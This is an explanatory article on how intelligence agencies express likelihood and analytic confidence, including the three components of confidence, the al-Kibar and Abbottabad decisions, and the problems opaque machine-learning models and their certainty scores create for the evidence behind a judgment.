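# Analytic confidence and likelihood when intelligence evidence comes through opaque AI models

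## How intelligence agencies state likelihood and confidence separately

Intelligence analysts describe two kinds of uncertainty when they give a judgment to their government. Likelihood is the estimated probability that a statement is true or that an event will occur. Analytic confidence, usually shortened to confidence, is how sound and stable the basis for that estimate is, and analysts usually rate it high, moderate or low. The US and British governments have written rules for stating the two separately. The practice developed when people did most of the reading, watching and translating behind a judgment, but machine-learning models now do a growing share of that work.

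The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies and writes their common rules. A paper on confidence levels that ODNI (2024) released gives an invented judgment that states both likelihood and confidence: "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgment". The word "probably" gives the likelihood, which is between 55% and 80% on the US scale. The second sentence rates the evidence and reasoning behind that likelihood. The analyst then explains the rating, which might be moderate because the photographs of Sylvanian troops are two days old or because a single agent supplied the date.

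Two estimates can give the same likelihood with very different confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and counted about as many heads as tails can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. An analyst who knows almost nothing about the two candidates in a foreign election may also say 50%, but with low confidence. One good opinion poll could move the election estimate to 80%, while another ten tosses will hardly move the coin estimate. A minister who reads only "50%" cannot tell which kind of estimate it is, and so cannot judge whether to wait a day for more information.

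Some combinations of likelihood and confidence still make little sense, and the ODNI paper treats "almost certainly" with low confidence as nonsensical. An analyst needs strong grounds to reach 95%, and would have no reason to rate those grounds low. Weak evidence should therefore usually lower the confidence and also keep the likelihood away from the ends of the scale.

### The American and British scales

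The US rules are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which applies to every US intelligence agency. The second of its nine "tradecraft standards" (standards for working methods) covers uncertainty. To express a likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms, which share the same seven probability ranges. British analysts also use seven ranges, called the Probability Yardstick. Its current wording is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

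| US terms (either set) | US band | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
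| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales look alike, but their differences can mislead a reader. "Unlikely" can mean 44% in an American product but only up to about 35% in a British one. The American bands touch, while the British ranges have gaps between them, so an estimate of 50% is a "roughly even chance" on the American scale and has no term on the British one. Neither scale has a term for complete certainty that something will or will not happen.

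The width of a likelihood band does not depend on the analyst's confidence. On the American scale, "likely" covers 25 percentage points whether the analyst has an intercepted order or a rumour. Readers can't learn anything about the evidence from the likelihood word alone, so the analyst has to describe it in the confidence statement.

Directive 203 is much looser about confidence than about likelihood. An analyst's confidence "may be based on the logic and evidentiary base that underpin it", which includes the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's own understanding of the topic. "High confidence" appears only as an example of a confidence level. The directive gives no table of confidence levels to match its table of probabilities, and no criteria for telling moderate from low. It does say that analysts should note what causes their uncertainty, such as old information or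 gaps in knowledge, and explain how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should also name the developments that would make them more or less uncertain.

An intelligence product that uses a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. "We have high confidence that Sylvania will probably invade" breaks this rule. A hurried reader may let "high" strengthen "probably" and conclude that invasion is close to certain, when the analyst meant a well-founded estimate of 55% to 80%. Using two sentences lets the analyst give a separate number or rating, and a separate explanation, for likelihood and for confidence.

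The British guidance, published on 24 March 2025, goes further on confidence. It comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for British analysts. According to the guidance, the Yardstick uses words because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The Yardstick also discourages analysts from writing that something "might happen" without stating how probable it is.

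For confidence, British analysts assign an Analytical Confidence Rating (AnCR) of high, moderate or low. The guidance defines analytical confidence as the "soundness and stability of the foundations" of the likelihood estimate. Analysts work out the rating with an evaluation tool that has three categories:

- Information base covers the information and sources on which the assessment rests. For the Sylvanian invasion, these might be a handful of photographs and one agent.
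- Analytical rigour covers how the analysts examined that information, for example whether they tested the idea that the troops were only on exercise.
- Complexity and volatility covers the subject itself, including how fast the situation is changing. Ceasefire talks that might succeed overnight would count here.

The third category explains why the definition includes the word "stability". An estimate based on excellent sources and careful reasoning can still go out of date quickly, and the British rating allows for that. Each rating comes with a written statement of the specific source and effect of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how the analysts could raise their confidence. The guidance presents the common tool as a way to make ratings less subjective and more consistent, but it gives no weights for the three categories, so outsiders cannot reproduce a rating.

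### How the separation arose

American analysts used the word "confidence" long before they agreed on its meaning. The paper that ODNI released traces the usage to the 1950s, when analysts attached confidence to estimated numbers, much as statisticians attach margins of error. A 1953 memorandum on Soviet bloc production statistics suggested restating each estimate to show the relative degree of confidence in it. Sherman Kent, known in the profession as the father of intelligence analysis, did not discuss confidence in "Words of Estimative Probability", his 1964 essay on the language of likelihood.

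In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's analytic service, piloted a system similar to today's. Its analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter for their confidence in the source material. The agency soon discontinued the pilot. In 1984, after a contentious estimate on Soviet chemical weapons, an interagency committee produced a "Confidence Level Table" that matched likelihood phrases with ranges of probability, so even specialists were using "confidence" to mean likelihood.

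Between 2000 and 2002, US intelligence agencies stated explicit confidence levels more often in their joint assessments, called National Intelligence Estimates, but did not define them. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, for example, did not explain its confidence language. Its analysis was flawed, and the search after the 2003 invasion found no such weapons. Readers could see how sure the analysts sounded on each point but had no common standard for working out what that confidence was based on.

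The Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which requires reviewers to check whether intelligence products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but did not define the levels. Most agencies adopted the high, moderate and low levels used by the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the joint estimates, but applied different criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first, while some also considered assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. An analyst on an internal forum in 2012–13 suspected that colleagues were "trying to communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

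Senior officials complained that they could not follow the statements. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, responded with guidance distinguishing the probability of an event from how convinced the analyst was of the judgment, which he tied mainly to trust in the sources. He directed the National Intelligence Council and contributors to the President's Daily Brief, the president's morning intelligence summary, to put the two in separate statements. Other offices could still decide whether to use confidence levels. The 2015 revision of Directive 203 made this separation part of the common rules. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, and what a confidence level measures remains in dispute.

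The 2015 text is still in force. ODNI has since made two technical amendments, one on the role of its analytic ombuds, who hears complaints about biased or politicised analysis, and one on annual training in the standards. A December 2022 law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*, required the training. Neither amendment is described as changing the probability bands or the rule on separate sentences. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes Directive 203, under a notice that all such policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". Neither that list nor the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* shows a successor.

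Congress may soon write Directive 203 into law, which would prevent ODNI from dropping the standards simply by revising its own policy. In August 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommended a bill that would do this in section 603.

### Where opaque models enter the evidence

*AI and expertise*, an article on the CIA's website by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. A military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so relies on an intelligence service to observe them (sensing) and work out what the observations mean (sense-making). Agencies now in turn delegate parts of both jobs to machine-learning models.

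A machine-learning model is a program that its developers fit to examples instead of writing out rule by rule. To build a tank detector, they collect photographs in which people have marked the tanks. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until its marks closely match the human ones. The detector may work very well, but a person cannot read its numbers as a list of reasons for its marks.

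An opaque model is one whose route from input to output the analyst cannot follow. The model may be too complex, like the tank detector, or its details may be secret, either because a company will not disclose how it trained the model or because the details are classified above the analyst's clearance. A contract or a clearance can give the analyst access to secret details, but neither will make a billion numbers understandable. By contrast, a simple spreadsheet might score ships for smuggling risk by adding two points for a recent change of flag and three for a gap in the ship's position signals. An analyst who doubts a score of five can see where it came from and check both facts, whereas an opaque model gives the analyst little beyond the score.

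Model-derived evidence is information an analyst has only because a model detected, translated, matched, summarised or predicted it. Suppose a detector flags forty tanks in a clearing near the Freedonian border. If the analyst opens the photograph and sees forty tanks, the sighting no longer depends on the model. If the tanks are under netting and the detector found them in radar data that no one in the office can read, the sighting depends entirely on the model. Even when the analyst can see the tanks, a claim that Sylvania has none elsewhere still depends on the model if the detector searched ten thousand other images and flagged nothing, and nobody looked at those images.

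The other points of entry differ mainly in how hard they are to check:

- In translation, an intercepted order may turn on a verb that can mean either "attack" or "exercise". An analyst who does not know the language will see only the version the model chose.
- In matching, a model compares a face, a voice or a ship's track with a file of known ones and returns a candidate, often with a model score, which is the number or phrase by which a model expresses its own certainty.
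- A summary of three hundred reports can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the one report that contradicted the rest. Nothing on the page will show the gap.
- In drafting, a model may propose the wording of the judgment itself, including the "probably" and the "moderate confidence". The analyst then has to decide whether those words reflect the evidence or merely sound like the usual phrasing.

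Neither the American directive nor the British guidance mentions any of this, though both have places where it could go. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, and to separate underlying information from assumptions and judgments. Model output makes the second requirement harder to meet. "Forty tanks in the clearing" reads like information, but if a detector counted them, it is an inference made by a method the analyst cannot inspect. In the British scheme, the same detector could affect all three categories of the AnCR. Its output is part of the information base, and whether anyone checked that output is a matter of analytical rigour. If Sylvania has started to paint or hide its tanks differently, that change falls under the volatility of the situation, and it may have made the detector less reliable than it was in testing.

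American agencies are moving quickly to use such systems. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described the agency's plans in a speech on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic software will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. They will also sort incoming material and flag trends for people to review. Ellis said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

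Ellis said that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and a second version of the story, Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, adds that humans would stay involved. That assurance supports a confidence statement less than it may seem to, because a person can approve a draft without being able to check the translation or summary it relies on. If the same software drafts a judgment and compares it with the standards, that comparison is also weaker than a colleague's independent reading.

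Ellis also wants to spread the work over several suppliers, so that no single company can constrain how the CIA uses AI. This may protect the agency's freedom to operate, but it complicates the analyst's task. A model's track record, meaning its measured results on cases whose true answers later became known, applies only to that model and that kind of work, so an agency that changes supplier has to start a new record. The CIA's leadership does not intend to wait for perfect assurance. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist".

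In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces began planning to intercept it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The report was wrong because an analyst, who had prepared it with the help of AI, had misidentified the cargo. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives this explanation, relaying CNN's account from four anonymous sources. The public accounts are not enough to firmly divide the blame between the analyst and the software. A commander deciding whether to board the ship would have needed to know both how likely it was that the ship was carrying such components and how much of that estimate depended on work that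 no person had checked.

Labels are a partial solution. Section 703 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would have the intelligence community's chief AI officer review how agencies label information that AI has generated or modified, and section 706 would require labels on AI outputs that inform lethal targeting. ODNI already has a separate AI directive, number 505, from January 2025. With a label, the commander would have known that a model contributed to the report. To rate confidence as high, moderate or low, an analyst would still need to know what the model did and how often it gets that kind of task wrong.

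## What a confidence level measures

An analyst might rate confidence as moderate because the sources are thin, because colleagues disagree, or because better photographs will arrive tomorrow. A minister should respond differently to each, but the word "moderate" covers them all. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, argues that confidence has three corresponding components, which can rise and fall separately.

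Reliability of available evidence is the extent to which a judgment rests on facts about the case itself rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. A doctor who knows only that a disease is rare may tell a patient that she almost certainly does not have it. Another doctor may tell her the same after running every available test. Both give the same likelihood, but only the second doctor can defend it with evidence about this patient.

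The range of reasonable opinion is how far apart well-informed people's estimates could be. It can be wide even when the evidence is good. For example, climate scientists base sea-level forecasts on detailed simulations, but teams that use different models or data often reach substantially different results. The range can also be narrow when the evidence is poor, if everyone shares a strong assumption.

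Responsiveness to new information is how much the estimate would probably move if analysts kept working on it. The less it would move, the higher the confidence. How much it would move depends on what is left to find and on how much time and money the government will spend looking. Any estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 involves a lot of speculation, and experts can disagree widely about it. But another month of study would hardly change it, so by this measure alone an analyst could hold the estimate with high confidence.

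Agencies often use other criteria, such as the number of sources. Friedman and Zeckhauser think some of these are only proxies for something more basic. A single decisive source can support a sound judgment, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction. They do not claim that their list of components is complete, but they chose the components to match the steps of Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts with an assumption, revises it in light of evidence, and expects to revise it again when more evidence arrives.

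### A worked example

Friedman and Zeckhauser express all three components through second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which probability the evidence supports. An analyst who estimates 80% may think 75% is nearly as defensible and 40% is very hard to defend. If the analyst weighted every figure from 0% to 100% by how credible it seemed, the weights would form a curve. The analyst's best estimate is the weighted average of those figures.

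Suppose two offices use different models to find hidden missile launchers in satellite images, and people have checked some of the sites each model flagged. Office A has checked eight flags, and seven were right. Office B has checked 98, and 79 were right. Each office wants to know the probability that its model's next flag will be right.

Statisticians often describe such cases with a Beta distribution, a family of curves set by two numbers, one for right flags and one for wrong flags. Someone with no starting view adds one imaginary flag to each count, so office A has Beta(8,2) and office B has Beta(80,20). For Beta(a,b), the credibility of a success rate p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and the average is a/(a + b). Both offices therefore estimate 80%, but office A's curve is wider and shifts more with each new flag.

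| | Office A, Beta(8,2) | Office B, Beta(80,20) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 80% | 80% |
| Middle 90% of the curve | 57–96% | 73–86% |
| Estimate if the next flag is wrong | 73% | 79% |
| Estimate if the next flag is right | 82% | 80% |

The width of the curve represents the range of reasonable opinion. Office A's curve runs from "likely" to "almost certain" on the American scale, while office B's is much narrower. Responsiveness is how far the average may move. One more wrong flag takes office A from 8/10 to 8/11, or about 73%, and office B from 80/100 to 80/101, or about 79%. But if nobody can reach any more of the flagged sites, office A's estimate will stay at 80% simply because no one can test it further.

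A third office shows what reliability adds. Office C has checked only two flags, one right and one wrong, but it gives the manufacturer's assurances the same weight as six more correct flags, so its curve is Beta(8,2), the same as office A's. Friedman and Zeckhauser measure reliability by comparing an analyst's curve with the one that the same evidence would give someone with no starting view. For office A, the two curves are the same. For office C, the comparison curve is Beta(2,2), with an average of 50%. The manufacturer's assurances therefore account for 30 percentage points of office C's estimate, and a reader could not tell this from the estimate or the width of the curve.

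Few intelligence questions come with counts like these. An invasion happens once or not at all, and an agent's report cannot be converted into a fixed number of flags. Friedman and Zeckhauser define the three ideas numerically to show that they are coherent and distinct, but leave open whether analysts should put numbers on them in practice.

### Keynes and the climate panel

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction between the probability of a conclusion and the "weight" of the evidence for it. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes compared two urns of black and white balls, one known to hold equal numbers of each and one whose mix is unknown. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument for that figure has more weight when the mix is known.

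In the launcher example, weight corresponds roughly to the total count, 10 for office A and 100 for office B, and probability is the share of flags that were right. Another wrong flag would lower office A's estimate to 73% while raising its weight to 11. It would also widen the curve slightly, raising the standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, from 12.1 to 12.9 percentage points. More evidence can thus leave an analyst less sure which estimate is right, so the number of sources is a poor guide to the range of reasonable opinion. Keynes was not sure that weight had much practical significance.

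The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, makes a comparable distinction. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. These ratings correspond closely to reliability and range. Authors combine them into one of five confidence levels and use a separate scale for likelihood. They can also report the evidence and agreement ratings, so readers can distinguish strong evidence that experts interpret differently from weak evidence on which they agree.

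The panel has no scale for responsiveness, perhaps because its readers rarely have to choose between acting this week and acting next week. The British AnCR comes closer with its category for complexity and volatility, but that category includes changes in the world, which Friedman and Zeckhauser leave out of responsiveness. In their sense, responsiveness covers whether a new photograph would change today's estimate of where Osama bin Laden lives, but not whether he might move house.

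Being official should not give any of these schemes much authority. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) points out that organisations' dictionaries of uncertainty terms vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them.

### The reactor at al-Kibar

In the spring of 2007, US intelligence acquired dozens of photographs taken inside and outside a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Analysts matched its windows, doors and ducts with satellite images and concluded that it was a nuclear reactor. According to the press transcript *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials then told President George W. Bush they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters. They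 had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor, and low confidence that it was for a weapons program.

The officials believed all four statements. One insisted that the ratings showed how much evidence lay behind each statement, not whether officials were "more or less sure" of it. They thought the reactor was for weapons because it had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, so they could see no other use for its plutonium. But they had not found a plant in the region for extracting plutonium from used fuel, or the other parts of a weapons program.

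Michael Hayden, then the CIA director, writes in his memoir that he told Bush he could give the judgment about weapons only "with low confidence". According to Hayden, whom Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, Bush replied that his policy on pre-emptive attack required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike. Israel bombed the site on 6 September 2007.

According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, analysts were virtually certain that the site was military. The paper released by ODNI calls near-certainty with low confidence nonsensical. The paper is right if confidence means the range of reasonable opinion, because an average of 97% leaves little room for credible estimates far below it. But if confidence means the reliability of direct evidence, the combination makes sense, because the analysts had ruled out the other uses they could think of without finding the rest of the program. A critic could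 still argue that ruling out the alternatives is strong evidence, so the rating should have been higher. The word "low" did not indicate which meaning Bush should apply, and the officials had to explain it at length to reporters the following year.

Responsiveness may also have favoured waiting. Friedman and Zeckhauser write that analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, which left time to gather more evidence. The officials in the 2008 briefing described a much closer deadline, saying that the reactor could have started at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely. Both accounts can be true, since a reactor has to run for some time before anyone can extract plutonium from its fuel. But a president who waited for proof of a weapons program risked letting the reactor start.

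After the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited the site in August 2026 and confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that the agency's head said the nearly complete plant could have made material for nuclear weapons. When reporters asked in 2008 where Syria would have got its uranium, officials had nothing they could share. The agency has now found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The analysts' high-confidence judgment was correct, but these findings do not settle their low-confidence judgment, because the ability to make weapons material does not prove that Syria had a program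 to use it.

### The compound in Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the answers from published accounts. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%, and most people said about 80%. Michael Morell, then the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. The lowest estimates, of 30% or 40%, came from a "Red Team" instructed to argue against the evidence.

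The advisers' opinions ranged widely, though they all had the same intelligence. Morell told Obama that they disagreed because of their past experience. Counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after recent successes. Morell had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and distrusted conclusions built on circumstantial evidence.

Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty as opposed to actually providing you with more useful information". Friedman and Zeckhauser say he concluded that the odds were about 50/50, which gave too much weight to the lowest estimates. Four of the estimates he heard (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) average 69%. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, cites the same complaint to dispute that reading. Obama may have meant only that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. In an interview carried by WUSF (2014),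 Friedman suggested that advisers should have given Obama a single likelihood, a weighted average of their views, and stated separately how much confidence they had.

When officials first brought Obama the idea in autumn 2010, he asked for other ways to collect information about the compound. By the following spring they had tried the feasible ones, and none had conclusively identified the people inside. Each week of waiting increased the chance that the occupants would notice the surveillance or leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that changed between those dates, and that this change was decisive. American forces raided the compound at the start of May 2011 and found bin Laden there.

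Friedman and Zeckhauser also compare the two presidents. The evidence and agreement about al-Kibar were stronger than those about Abbottabad, but Bush waited and Obama acted. This comparison needs care because it treats al-Kibar as a single judgment. The evidence was much stronger that the building was a reactor than that it served a weapons program, and Bush's objection concerned the program. Bombing another state's reactor also carries different risks from raiding a house. Friedman and Zeckhauser know of no case in which officials discussed all three components together. The two episodes are good evidence that confidence affects decisions, but they cannot show how much each component contributed.

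### Two experiments

To separate the components, Friedman and Zeckhauser ran an experiment in August 2016 with 223 national security officials taking a mid-career course at the National War College in Washington. About a third came from civilian agencies, and 12% were officers from other countries. The response rate was 88%.

Each official read about three proposed actions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and restrictions on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. The researchers varied the details at random. In the rescue, for example, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at either 60% or 75%. They had either little or a lot of reliable evidence, and they disagreed either minimally or significantly. Further investigation either could substantially change their estimate or would not. The officials then used seven-point scales to rate whether leaders should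 approve the action or gather more information first, and whether the action would be ethically problematic or hard to defend in public.

The likelihood and all three components each had a statistically significant effect on the answers to at least two of the four questions. Likelihood, disagreement and responsiveness had effects significant at the 5% level on whether to approve the action, while reliability narrowly missed that level (p = 0.06). Responsiveness affected willingness to wait twice as much as it affected any other answer. Reliability mattered most to whether the officials thought the action would be hard to defend in public.

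Disagreement had an effect that the researchers did not expect, because it mattered most to whether officials wanted more information. The average support for waiting, on the seven-point scale, suggests why:

| | Estimate could change | Estimate would not change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials wanted to wait when further work could change the estimate, whether or not the analysts agreed. When further work would not help, they still hesitated if the analysts disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as a sensible two-step rule, in which officials ask first whether they would learn anything by waiting and then whether the experts agree. Hesitating after reading that more work would not change the estimate may also be a way of putting off an uncomfortable choice.

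The second experiment tested whether people could tell the components apart when making their own estimates. The researchers recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person estimated the probabilities of ten political events from a list of twenty, such as Hillary Clinton winning the 2016 US presidential election. They then rated on five-point scales whether they could defend the estimate with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and whether further study could substantially change their own.

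Respondents gave all three components the same rating only 17% of the time. In a quarter of cases, the highest and lowest ratings were at least three points apart. Careless answers could produce such gaps, so the researchers checked whether the gaps followed a pattern from question to question. After allowing for differences between respondents and for their other ratings, 65% of the question-by-question differences were significant at the 5% level. On Clinton's chances, for example, respondents reported unusually good evidence and stable estimates, but expected unusually wide disagreement.

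The first experiment shows that officials will use information about each component if someone writes it out for them, which a bare "moderate confidence" would not have done. The second shows that untrained people distinguish the components consistently, but not that they rate them correctly. Someone may, for example, wrongly feel sure that further study would not change an estimate. Neither experiment can show how large the effects would be in a real crisis, and Friedman and Zeckhauser do not claim otherwise.

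### Should only the probability matter?

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not directly use confidence. Under this theory, a decision maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. Two estimates of 80% should then lead to the same choice, even if one comes from eight checked flags and the other from 98.

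The 2014 article by Friedman and Zeckhauser accepts that a decision that cannot wait should rest on a single probability. Suppose that a president finds 40% and 80% equally credible as estimates of the chance that bin Laden is in the house. This is like drawing a marble from one of two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%, without knowing which is which. The chance of drawing red is half of 40% plus half of 80%, or 60%. If the higher estimate is twice as credible as the lower, the chance becomes 67%. Any range of probabilities can be reduced to a single figure in this way. With no other information, "50 to 70%" and "20 to 100%" both average 60%, so they should have the same effect on a president who must choose now.

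Most people resist this conclusion. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that, whether red or black wins, they would rather bet on an urn they know to be half red and half black than on one with an unknown mix. Taken literally, this means they think red and black each have less than an even chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible. Most decision theorists therefore regard this dislike of ambiguity as a mistake. On this view, a cautious president should give more weight to the harm of a failed raid without changing the probability.

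Confidence can still matter within the theory, because a president can often wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three situations in which the estimate today is 70% but the possible results of a month's work differ. To compare the value of waiting in each, suppose finding bin Laden has a value of 100, raiding the wrong house −150, and not raiding 0. Raiding now then has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150, or 25, and a raid is worthwhile only if the estimate is above 60%.

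| What the estimate may be after a month | Raiding now | Waiting, then choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, with equal chances | 25 | 25 |
| 0% (5% chance), 50% (20%) or 80% (75%) | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0% (15% chance), 70% (50%) or 100% (35%) | 25 | 47.5 |

When the estimate can move only between 60% and 80%, no result would give the president a reason to call off the raid, so waiting gains nothing. When the month may settle the question, the president has a 35% chance of a certain success worth 100 and a 50% chance of facing the same gamble as today, worth 25. In the remaining 15% of cases, the president avoids raiding the wrong house. The total is 35 + 12.5, or 47.5. Waiting is better if its gain of 22.5 over raiding now exceeds the harm from delay, such as the risk that bin Laden leaves. The possible future estimates must average 70% in every row, because an analyst who expected the figure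 to rise should already have raised it.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) observed that low confidence can be a reason to wait for more intelligence. In 2014 they went further, arguing that a description of the information's current quality should have little influence on a decision. In their later paper on the three components of confidence, they again gave reliability and range a role, for ethical and political reasons.

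Many people think it is unethical for a government to harm someone without concrete evidence about that person. Suppose 80% of the vehicles on a road belong to militants. A commander could estimate an 80% chance that the next vehicle belongs to militants without knowing anything about its driver, but few people would accept that as grounds for a strike. Courts follow a similar principle when they tell juries to ignore stereotypes and hearsay, however convincing.

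A defender of expected-utility theory can reply that injustice and public anger are also outcomes, so the decision maker should include them when calculating expected utility. This reply preserves the theory, but to put a value on the injustice of a strike, the commander still needs to know how much of the estimate comes from evidence about this vehicle, which can't be learned from the likelihood alone.

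### Whether to keep confidence levels

Another objection is that, although confidence matters, analysts may be unable to separate it from likelihood. The paper that ODNI released came from the National Intelligence University, which teaches intelligence staff, and uses information up to April 2019. The researchers argue that the factors that matter for estimating likelihood matter equally for rating confidence, so neither analysts nor readers can tell what the rating adds. They also report complaints that confidence levels give a false sense of precision and that using them in intelligence misapplies a tool suited only to statistics.

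The launcher example answers part of this criticism. Office B's likelihood and confidence come from the same 98 checks, but the likelihood depends on the share of flags that were right, while the confidence depends largely on how many flags people checked. Two measures can therefore give a reader different information even when they use the same facts. Likelihood and confidence overlap most near the ends of the scale.

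The criticism is stronger as a description of analysts' practice. The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear program distinguished likelihood from confidence in its opening pages. Its key judgments then used "confidence" 19 times to express probability, as Friedman and Zeckhauser found, and never gave both measures for the same judgment. A reader told with "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons program could not work out the odds that it had. The 2015 rule on separate sentences addresses wording but does not define what analysts should measure.

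The university's researchers set out four options and asked their readers to choose:

- Reinforce the present system. Agencies would keep the levels, agree on clear definitions and apply them in the same way. This might reduce what looks like a habit of rating most products "moderate". The researchers recommend a trial that agencies are willing to see fail. They also warn that this option assumes the basic idea is sound, which they doubt.
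- Refine the levels. Agencies would take the idea apart and rebuild it, for example because it misses an important aspect of certainty or cannot register a significant change.
- Replace the levels with another way of measuring and conveying uncertainty.
- Do nothing.

One way to refine the levels would be to state the three components separately, and the experiments give this option better support than reinforcement has. If one person can rate an estimate as well supported but open to wide disagreement, a single rating of "moderate" will hide that difference, however clearly the term is defined. But separate statements would make reports longer, and agencies would need to check whether analysts rate each component accurately. They could start with responsiveness, which is the easiest to check because an analyst who says that an estimate will not move much within a month can look at it again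 a month later.

One reason the researchers give for re-examining confidence levels is that artificial intelligence offers new ways to calculate and convey uncertainty. A model can attach a figure to every flag it raises, but even if office C received such figures from its launcher detector, 30 points of its estimate could still depend on the manufacturer's word.

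## What a model's certainty score does and does not say

Office C's launcher detector might flag a clearing with a score of 80%. Before using that score, an analyst has to know how the software produced it, because models calculate scores in different ways. Image detectors usually apply a fixed formula. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many translation tools, allow three other methods. An engineer can read the probabilities the model used while writing, a user can ask the model how certain it is, or someone can repeat the question and count how often the answers agree.

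### Four ways to produce a score

Most detectors are classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. A launcher detector might sort each patch of an image into launcher, lorry or empty ground. Its last step gives every category a raw number, z, and a formula called softmax turns these into shares that add up to 1:

share of a category = exp(z for that category) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all categories

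Raw numbers of 3, 1 and 0 become shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The shares add up to 100% whatever the image contains, so the model would divide them among launcher, lorry and empty ground even for a picture of a fairground ride.

The formula does not ensure that these shares match how often the detector is right, even though they look like probabilities. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that the neural networks of the time, the type of model behind most image detectors, tended to give scores well above their accuracy. Engineers could correct much of the excess by dividing all the raw numbers by one constant, which they chose using images kept out of training. With a constant of 2, the launcher's share in the example falls from 84% to 63% for the same image and detector, and launcher remains the top category.

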